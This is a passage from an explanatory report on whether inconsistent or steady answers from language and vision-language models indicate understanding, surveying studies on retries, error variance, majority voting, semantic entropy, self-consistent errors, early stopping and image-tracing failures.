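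In 235 of the 320 combinations, the models solved every problem at least once. Most of the unsolved problems were in base 7 multiplication, where the models failed to solve 40% of problems on average.

Liu and colleagues warn that 32 failed tries do not prove a permanent limit. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 32 tries 72% of the time. Some attempts may also have failed because the model reached the 10,240-token limit before finishing a calculation it had the right method for. Attempts at base 7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens.

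### Restarting a failed attempt partway through

Retrying from the beginning shows whether a model can solve a problem, but not where an attempt went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for that point in wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and had the model finish it again from the start and from many points along the way, usually eight times from each point.

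They treated a solution as recoverable at a given point if more than 10% of the new endings were correct from there or from some later point. They then sorted failures into three kinds. In a capability gap, the solution was not recoverable even from the start. In a near miss, it was recoverable at every point they tested, so the model could still have reached the right answer near the end. In the third kind, the solution was recoverable at first but not after a particular step. For example, a model might choose a valid approach, get a sign wrong, and carry the error through the rest of the solution.

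Capability gaps were the most common kind of failure for both models, and fewer than half of the wrong solutions were recoverable from the start, so slips can't explain most of the wrong answers on these problems. But a model almost never solves a problem that falls in a capability gap. When it solves a problem only some of the time, its failures are more likely to be of the other two kinds.

Even those failures are not always cases of a good method ruined by one slip. Many of the solutions were already likely to fail. Just before the fatal step, the best remaining chance of success was usually low, and it was above 25% in only some cases.

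Subhnil and colleagues found that the fatal step tended to come late in a solution. By contrast, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors often appear early and then spread through steps that each seem to follow from the last. It studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the AMC and AIME competitions and used another model to judge each step. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can make a mistake early and still be able to correct it for some time. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics* also found that the model could sometimes recover when it continued again from the same point.

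A model may not detect the step that ruins its solution. Subhnil and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the 8-billion-parameter model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The classifier gave 81% of the solutions with a fatal step at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of the near misses. This is only weak evidence that the model failed to detect the fatal step, because another classifier they trained differently on the same activity rated the solutions with a fatal step lower than the near misses.

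### Are the errors random or systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a broader approach and measured how much of a model's error changes from one attempt to the next. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

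Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

The squared-error version is the easiest to work out by hand. In each attempt, the chosen answer gets a 1 and every other answer gets a 0, and the error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct pattern. In the prime example, with 13 answers of 10, five of 9 and two of 11, the average error is 0.70. Of this, 0.195 is bias² and 0.505 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.505/0.70, or 0.72. If the model had answered 9 all twenty times, its error-incoherence would be 0.

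Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each, so some of the variance on those tests may come from changing the prompt rather than from repeating the same one.

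Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning on every kind of test. We would expect this if slips build up over many steps, but question difficulty could also explain it, because models reason longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by dividing the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half, and the longer attempts were still much more incoherent.

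The two halves were about equally accurate, though, whereas the simple calculation predicts that longer attempts should be right less often because every extra step adds a risk of failure. Models may write more when they are finding and correcting mistakes, which would partly offset the extra risk. In line with this, models with a larger reasoning budget were more accurate, and all but Claude Sonnet 4 were also slightly less incoherent.

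The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that longer attempts may give more varied answers because a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. The variation would then be due to the questions, whichever model answered them. The experiment does not rule this out.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and ranked the questions' difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on the easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as incoherent or more so, although this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their average answer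 approached the correct one faster than their individual answers became consistent.

A toy experiment showed the same pattern where the right method was known. Hägele and colleagues trained very small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps. They measured variance across different starting points rather than across repeated attempts from the same one, so the result is only indirect evidence about unstable questions.

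Error-incoherence also has a serious weakness as a measure, because it is a share of the error rather than an amount. Suppose a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. Under the squared-error version, its error-incoherence then equals its success rate. If the model improves from 50% to 95%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.95, even though it makes only a tenth as many mistakes. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, another online critique, makes a similar objection and points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

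This could explain part of the result for hard questions, because accuracy on them improved fastest with size. It cannot be the whole explanation, because larger models were also more accurate and less incoherent on easy questions.

A high error-incoherence score does not show that a model has a sound method, either, since blind guessing among four options gives a score of 0.5. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Hägele and colleagues' results show that many errors on hard questions vary between attempts, but other evidence is needed to show whether a method produced the correct answers.

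### Consistency has lagged behind accuracy

If consistency tracked understanding, we might expect it to improve as models became more capable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. They tested the models on GAIA and on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with measures such as how well a model handles rewording, improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency, which counts steady failure as equal to steady success, stayed low for all the models, and even the newest ones did not reliably do better on both tests. Princeton's *Key Findings*, an online summary of the results, reports a substantial gap for every model between solving a task at least once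 and solving it every time.

Larger models were more reliable overall, although smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Models that reason before answering were also more reliable on average, but on τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent than models that don't.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency alone tracks understanding. If it did, the smaller models would often have understood the tasks at least as well as the larger ones while solving fewer of them. One could reasonably count only consistent success instead, but that measure would depend on accuracy as well as consistency.

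Improving a model can also make it less consistent, for a mathematical reason. Suppose one model always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven. A better model always solves five, solves four half the time, and never solves the last. Accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.6. The second model may be at least as good on every task, and less consistent only because it sometimes solves tasks that the first model never solved.

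Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Until models reach it, consistency matters to users even if it is a poor measure of understanding. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

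Children also go through an inconsistent stage as they learn. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that young children typically use several methods to do simple sums. To add 3 and 5, a child may remember the answer, count everything from one, or start at 5 and count up three more, and may switch methods from one day to the next. Children who discover a better method often keep using the old ones alongside it for a long time. In some of Siegler's studies, the children whose reasoning varied most at the start went on to learn more. So in people, mixed performance often comes before mastery. We cannot assume that a model with mixed answers is about to master a subject, because its parameters normally stay the same between attempts, while a child learns from each one. But the research gives another reason not to treat inconsistency as proof of a lack of understanding.

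### Faulty questions and answer keys

An ambiguous test question can make a model look inconsistent. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers are between 1 and 10. The answer is 10 if the ends count and 8 if they don't. If the test accepts only one of these answers, a model that counts correctly but reads the question each way half the time will score 50%.

A wrong answer key, by contrast, makes a model that always gives the true answer fail every time, which looks like a permanent inability. A model that occasionally makes the same mistake as the key, as Llama-3-8B did on one school word problem, will appear to be right some of the time. An overly strict marking program can also create permanent failures. In an experiment on pairs of mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues' program compared non-numerical answers as text, so it could reject a correct expression written in a different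 form.

Such faults affect the measures described above. Hägele and colleagues assumed that every answer key was correct, so if a key is wrong and a model consistently gives the true answer, their method counts this as bias. If a model switches between two reasonable readings of an ambiguous question, the method counts this as variance.

Faulty questions can make up a large part of a test. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier review by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser's team therefore used only the other 26 tasks for its main results, but also compared the models' scores on those 26 with their scores on all 50.

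Accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks. The models' confidence also matched their results better, which makes sense because the faulty tasks had penalised agents that were confident and right. But consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks do not seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency on this test. Some of them may even have made agents look more consistent, since an agent that follows the correct policy every time will fail every time if the answer key is wrong. However, with only 26 clean tasks and five runs of each, the comparison could easily have missed a small improvement in consistency.

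## Does steady agreement show that a model understands?

The argument from inconsistency assumes that a model that understands a question will answer it the same way every time. Even if that were true, a model could answer consistently without understanding the question. In Smith's own test, for example, Copilot was consistent on both questions and wrong all four times. Yet people who build software on language models often treat agreement among samples as a sign that an answer is right, and two common methods depend on it.

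### Why agreement is often a good sign

The simpler method is the majority vote, which takes several samples and keeps the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers, so correct attempts should agree more often than wrong ones. In the prime example, the vote picks the correct answer, 10, even though seven of the 20 samples were wrong.

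Voting over 40 sampled answers per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the GSM8K school word problems. A much smaller model, UL2-20B, scored zero with or without voting when it had to join the last letters of four names.

A vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a 30% success rate is enough if the wrong answers scatter. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. With enough samples, the right answer will get the most votes. But if a single wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, that answer will win, and taking more samples makes this more certain.

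The effect is easiest to see when there are only two possible answers:

| Success rate of one sample | Vote of 25 samples is right | Vote of 101 samples is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 15% | 2% |

Voting therefore makes answers steadier without improving the model's method. Someone who saw only the results of 101-sample votes would think the model always got the first question right and the second one wrong, when its individual answers to both varied.

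Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped answers by meaning. They had a model answer each question ten times, then used a second model to put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go in one group. In the version that needs only the answers, semantic entropy is the entropy of the sampled answers across these groups. A high value is a sign that the model may be making its answer up. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

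Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with a score called AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old. The method can also group answers wrongly. It treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

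Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it has learned a common misconception.

### Errors that repeat every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those errors. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 15 random samples. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. On SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at separating Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors from its correct answers, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for its self-consistent errors.

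That failure follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors don't vary, while correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the errors look more certain.

More surprisingly, methods that don't count votes also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.76 on inconsistent errors but 0.63 on self-consistent ones. The score of a classifier trained on the model's internal activity fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Adding the internal activity of a second model as it read the same answer raised the 0.79 to 0.87. This probably worked because different models make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

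Tan and colleagues compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. Some of these may be errors that were inconsistent in smaller models and became self-consistent as the models grew more confident. Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on the number of samples.

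Consistent wrong answers can be very common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course had collected the answers in batches of 50 samples per question. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The majority answer was more likely to be right when more samples agreed, but the link was weak, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

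On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. Overall, mini's majority answers were slightly more accurate (52% against 48%), even though the full model's answers were steadier.

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using one prompt and recording the model versions. The full model was again steadier, with average agreement of 89% against the other model's 82%, and the two were equally accurate. Both models date from 2025 and were not trained to reason at length before answering, so the figures may not apply to models that were.

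### Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Comparing different models makes it hard to tell how reasoning affects agreement, because the models also differ in size and training data. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose written reasoning can be turned on or off without changing its parameters. Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions on 1,171 problems from five tests, with eight samples per problem. Four other models answered the same problems, for a total of 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

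The main measure was the collision index, which is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the prime example, five of the seven wrong answers were 9 and two were 11. The index is (5 × 4 + 2 × 1) / (7 × 6), or 0.52. It would be 1 if all seven had been 9 and 0 if all seven had been different. The index excludes correct answers, so it measures how concentrated a model's errors are but not how many it makes.

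To track how often the model was in trouble, Althoubi also measured the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct. With eight samples, that means three or fewer. The table gives both measures:

| Test | Parameters | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8 billion | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
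| MATH-500 | 32 billion | 0.297 | 0.487 | 0.118 | 0.030 |
| AIME | 8 billion | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.798 | 0.170 |
| AIME | 32 billion | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.787 | 0.139 |
| AMC | 8 billion | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.305 | 0.060 |
| AMC | 32 billion | 0.163 | 0.594 | 0.314 | 0.048 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 billion | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.470 | 0.339 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 billion | 0.609 | 0.744 | 0.388 | 0.273 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 billion | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.214 | 0.150 |
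| MMLU-Pro | 32 billion | 0.590 | 0.771 | 0.186 | 0.114 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers were more concentrated when reasoning was on. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 1,024 times. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because all five tests used the same two models. Also, only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero.

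The collision index needs at least two wrong answers to a problem, and the model made far fewer mistakes when it reasoned. On MATH-500, the smaller version had two or more wrong answers on 25 problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off, so the index covered different sets of problems in the two modes. Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems, but the other nine all showed a difference in the same direction, and the typical difference hardly changed (0.12 instead of 0.13).

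Some agreement on multiple-choice tests comes from a bias toward certain answer positions. In Ding's study, shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%. Althoubi argues that this cannot explain the Qwen3 result, because the parameters and the prompt were the same in both modes.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious concern. If a key is wrong and reasoning helps the model find the correct answer every time, those answers will all count as the same error. The grading relied on matching the key, so it could not detect this.

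A plausible explanation for the effect is that reasoning removes careless slips, which produce scattered wrong answers. The remaining errors would then come more often from a misreading or a wrong method, which leads to the same wrong answer on each attempt. The experiment did not test this explanation.

With reasoning on, the share of problems that the model got mostly wrong fell from 0.369 to 0.136, averaged over the ten comparisons. But when the model was wrong, it was more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. For majority voting, these two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote of eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. The reasoning models had much less room to improve, though, and both groups gained about a quarter of the maximum possible improvement.

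Agreement also remained a useful signal in this study. For the smaller Qwen3 on MATH-500, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 when reasoning was on and 0.95 when it was off. On the other four tests together, the scores were about 0.8 and 0.87, respectively. Steady answers are a much better sign of correctness on school competition problems than on graduate-level science.

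### Why do wrong answers agree?

Samples might agree on a wrong answer because each one is separately likely to give it, or because something links the samples in a batch. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate these two explanations using Ding's data. For each question, they estimated how often a model gave each answer, leaving out the batch under study. They then simulated votes drawn independently at those rates, kept the simulated batches in which a wrong answer won, and compared their level of agreement with that of the real batches.

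The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open models with a fixed prompt, and the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement in those samples.

We would expect the result for the open models, because separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same probabilities. The unexplained part in Ding's data may come from the participants' different prompts, which could shift a model's preferences between batches. A further simulation that allowed for such shifts more than accounted for the gap on AIME. This explanation is not certain, though, because the GPT-4.1 and open-model data differ in both the models and the collection method.

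If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, more samples will measure that preference more precisely, but they cannot show that the answer is wrong. The simulation also does not show where the preference came from.

A second model may have different preferences, as Tan and colleagues found, but it may not. Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered the definitions of technical terms to make them false, and every model they tested accepted 69 of the false versions.

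In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. One of these definitions described a standby part that takes over when a failure occurs. The researchers had removed the words "in a primary element", so the definition no longer specified what had failed. The reasoning models may have filled in the missing words from background knowledge without treating the gap as a mistake. Many human readers would probably do the same. Sometimes a model mentioned the problem in its reasoning and accepted the definition anyway.

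### When an answer stops changing

An answer can also look settled within a single attempt. Reasoning models sometimes write thousands of tokens, which is expensive, so some systems ask the model for its current answer at regular intervals and stop once it has given the same one several times in a row. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested whether stopping this way is safe.

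Researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write 1,500 full solutions to MATH-500 problems. They then went back and requested an answer after every 64 tokens of each solution, without letting these requests affect the original text. In nearly every solution, three answers in a row agreed at some point, with no sign of hesitation such as the word "wait". The first time this happened, the answer was right in only 50.5% of cases, while the finished solutions were right 90.7% of the time. In one solution, the model gave 37 ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46.

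Many of the early answers seem to have been placeholders that the model gave because it had to answer. When Mo and colleagues reworded the request at the same point in a solution, the answer changed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the text, but only 16% in the final third.

Waiting for more agreement helped, but it saved fewer tokens. A rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, and about one in nine stops came at an answer that the model would later have changed. Of 216 such stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a mistake, while only 16 kept a right answer that it would have replaced with a wrong one.

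Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 agreement-based rules for stopping a model's reasoning early, and none met any of the three standards for accuracy and savings they had set in advance. A different method, which uses the probability the model gives a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met all three. At its most cautious setting, it saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Stopping early was therefore workable, but agreement was a poor signal for when to do it.

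This kind of agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate samples. All the requests include the same unfinished solution, so one early mistake can affect every answer. Separate samples at least start from the question. The tests covered only competition mathematics and models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Right answers that do not carry over

The steady answers so far have been wrong, but a model can also give a steady, correct answer without understanding much, if it cannot use what it has just stated. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for such cases and named them after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

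They start from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so a person who defines a haiku correctly can usually recognize and write one. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a correct answer to the same exam question is weaker evidence that they understand.

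The researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating new ones, and 0.40 for editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

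The researchers doubled the classification figure so that 1 would mean guessing. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three figures to undo the doubling, but the paper's description of the results says that only the classification figure was doubled.

Mancoridis and colleagues also wanted to know whether each model had one mistaken idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. The incoherence score was 0 if the model's answers always matched what it had been asked to write and 1 if they matched no more often than chance. The score averaged 0.22 over nine models and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

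Coherent models were not always better at using concepts, so a model can apparently apply a mistaken idea very consistently. In another test, the models wrote new questions about ideas they had handled correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. DeepSeek-R1 was more coherent than DeepSeek-V3 (0.04 against 0.13) but failed this test more often (0.50 against 0.38, again on a doubled scale). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were the least coherent of the nine but had two of the three lowest failure rates.

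The study collected each definition only once, so it did not test whether the answers stay the same across repeated samples, and it bears only indirectly on this question. If a model can define slant rhyme but cannot reliably recognize one, repeating the same correct definition a hundred times would not reveal the problem.

The LessWrong post argues that even in people, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding, since students often memorize definitions they cannot apply. It also points out that the researchers gave people no comparable test, even though the paper describes the models' combinations of right and wrong answers as ones no human would give. Still, the post accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize poorly, and guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time.

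The results also do not show that the models had no understanding. Someone guessing would misclassify half the examples, while the models misclassified 28%. They also produced acceptable new examples 60% of the time, which would be hard to do by luck. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists as misconceptions both the belief that models have "no understanding at all" and the belief that they think like people, and recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform. Queloz and Beckmann's polyphonic account, in which good and bad mechanisms work side by side, would also predict uneven results.

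All seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and only DeepSeek-R1 was built to reason at length before answering. Their failure rates are therefore not reliable estimates for the leading models of late 2026. But the gap between stating a rule and using it does not depend on those exact rates, and developers can test any model for it.

A model can therefore answer a question the same way every time without understanding it, and the answer can still be false. To test whether the model has the right method, researchers have to give it other questions that need the same method, such as a problem with new numbers or, for a model that reads images, the same picture redrawn.

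## What do unstable answers show about models that read images?

A model that answers questions about a picture can misread the picture or reason badly about it. A change in its answer from one attempt to the next therefore has more possible causes than it would with a text question.

### From pixels to an answer

The software cuts the picture into small square patches. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a picture of 640 by 640 pixels becomes 1,600 patches, though many models merge neighbouring ones to save computation. A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers describing the patch and its surroundings, and a connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these converted lists together with the question and writes its answer.

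The vision encoder normally produces the same numbers for the same picture on every attempt, apart from rounding, so randomness enters only when the language model samples its words. A clear misreading should therefore repeat. But if the encoder captures a detail only weakly, the language model may give two answers nearly equal probability, and random sampling then determines which one it produces.

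Suppose a chart shows sales of 40 in March and 55 in April, and a model is asked how much sales rose. The model might read April's bar as 55 on some attempts and 50 on others, which is a problem of perception. It might read both bars correctly but sometimes subtract wrongly, which is a problem of reasoning. Or it might hardly use the chart and guess a typical figure from the wording of the question. In each case, the model could still give the right answer some of the time.

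One way to separate perception from reasoning is to ask the model for the height of each bar before asking for the difference. Another is to give it the two heights as text. If it then subtracts correctly every time, the problem was in reading the chart.

### Removing or changing the image

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the picture by asking the same question without it. Suppose a model says that a dog is on the sofa in 12 of 20 samples with the picture and in 12 of 20 without it. Its answers probably come from the wording of the question and from what dogs usually do. If the model gives that answer in only 1 of 20 samples without the picture, the picture is affecting the answer, but not enough to make it consistent.

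Test scores need the same check. If "no" is the correct answer to 60% of the questions, a model that always answers "no" is perfectly consistent and scores 60% without using the pictures.

Removing the picture is a crude way to test whether a model uses it, because a missing picture is an unusual input and some models will refuse to answer. A model that reads the picture correctly may also give the same answer it would have guessed without it, such as "yellow" for the color of a banana. Swapping in a picture with a different correct answer avoids both problems. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) used NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two pictures that need different answers. A model that ignores the pictures and gives one fixed answer gets only one of the two right. This exposes guessing from the text, but it doesn't show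 whether a wrong answer came from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning.

### Steady failures at following a line

A model's mistakes can depend on features of the picture, whereas mistakes due mainly to chance would fall on different pictures each time the model took a test. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, using pictures of a spiral line with eight dots of different colours along it. The model had to list the colours in order. They kept the line the same length but wound it more tightly in some pictures, which brought neighbouring turns closer together. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% on the loosest spirals to 20.3% on the tightest, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 96.0% to 48.3%. Ten people were right on 98.6% of the tightest spirals.

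Each model attempted the same 300 pictures three times at its default settings. To measure how far the runs agreed on which pictures the model got right, Hong and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which two runs agree (both right or both wrong), and p_e is the share we would expect if the runs were unrelated. If two runs are each right half the time and agree on 80% of pictures, then p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

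Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Some of this agreement comes from mixing easy and hard spirals, since any two runs will tend to succeed on the loose ones and fail on the tight ones. The third column below shows the kappa that this mixing alone would produce, calculated from each model's accuracy at the three levels of tightness. The fourth shows how often two runs would disagree about a picture, given the measured kappa.

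| Model | Measured kappa | Kappa from tightness alone | Pictures on which two runs disagree | Joint failures with the same wrong sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 10% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.27 | 12% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.89 | 0.58 | 5% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.96 | 0.64 | 2% | 74.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 18% | 41.7% |

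The measured agreement is well above what tightness alone would produce, so each model tends to succeed on particular pictures and fail on others. Although there are 40,320 ways to order eight colours, two runs that both failed on a picture gave the same wrong order 42% to 74% of the time. A typical error was to follow the line for a while and then jump to a dot on the next turn of the spiral, and two runs that jump at the same place can easily give the same list.

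Hong and colleagues conclude that the failures are largely systematic, and these figures support that conclusion. But for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, the sequences differed in more than half of the joint failures. So a model can fail on a picture every time but give different wrong answers.

These runs may also make the models look steadier than they would be in ordinary use. The prompt asked for only a list of colours, so random sampling had few chances to change the outcome. When the models reasoned first, GPT-5.4 gained 55.5 percentage points on the tightest spirals, but most of the others gained little. On the tight spirals, they often stopped following the line and tried to work out its shape from the positions of the dots.

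The researchers traced part of the problem to the vision encoder. They drew a line alone or with one or two others nearby, then trained simple classifiers on the numbers that Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder produced for a single image patch. The classifiers could always name the dot in the patch, but their accuracy at naming the next dot along the line fell from 57% with no other lines to 37% with two. The model's own accuracy fell from 100% to 28%. This suggests that information about where the line goes weakened before reaching the language model. The classifiers are an imperfect measure, though, because they named only 57% of the next dots on solitary lines, all of which the model followed correctly.

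When Hong and colleagues asked the models how to trace a spiral, the models described much the same steps a person would, but following their own instructions barely improved their results.

### Labels that change between runs

Some judgments about images vary much more from run to run. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini models to look for signs of autism in 43 home videos of young children playing. Specialists had rated 12 as showing autism and 31 as typical. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the identical request five times at temperature zero. Its accuracy averaged 73.0%, and its best and worst runs differed by 7 percentage points.

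Seven points equals three of the 43 clips, but more may have changed label. To count the changes, the researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times in each of eight setups, using different random seeds and again setting the temperature to zero. Depending on the setup, 7 to 16 clips (16% to 37%) got different labels across the three runs.

Li and colleagues blame the provider's servers for the unstable answers, citing Horace He's work on rounding and batch sizes. They add that a model's hidden reasoning can also vary. They had no access to the servers and could not separate the two causes.

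This extra reasoning may explain the contrast with the spirals, but the tasks also differ. The dots on a line have one correct order, while a few minutes of play may contain only slight evidence for either label. Many clips could therefore be borderline, so that a small change in the reasoning is enough to switch the answer.

To make the labels steadier, the researchers used a fixed formula instead of the model to assign them. Gemini first lists the behaviour it sees and when it occurs. A second model call, without the video, adjusts the list for the child's age, and the formula then adds up the evidence. Compared with asking Gemini for a label directly, this raised average accuracy from 69% to 86%, and the number of clips labelled correctly in all three runs from 26 to 32.

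The formula always gives the same result for the same list, so for the eight clips whose labels still changed, the lists must have changed too. That narrows the cause to the viewing of the video or the age adjustment.

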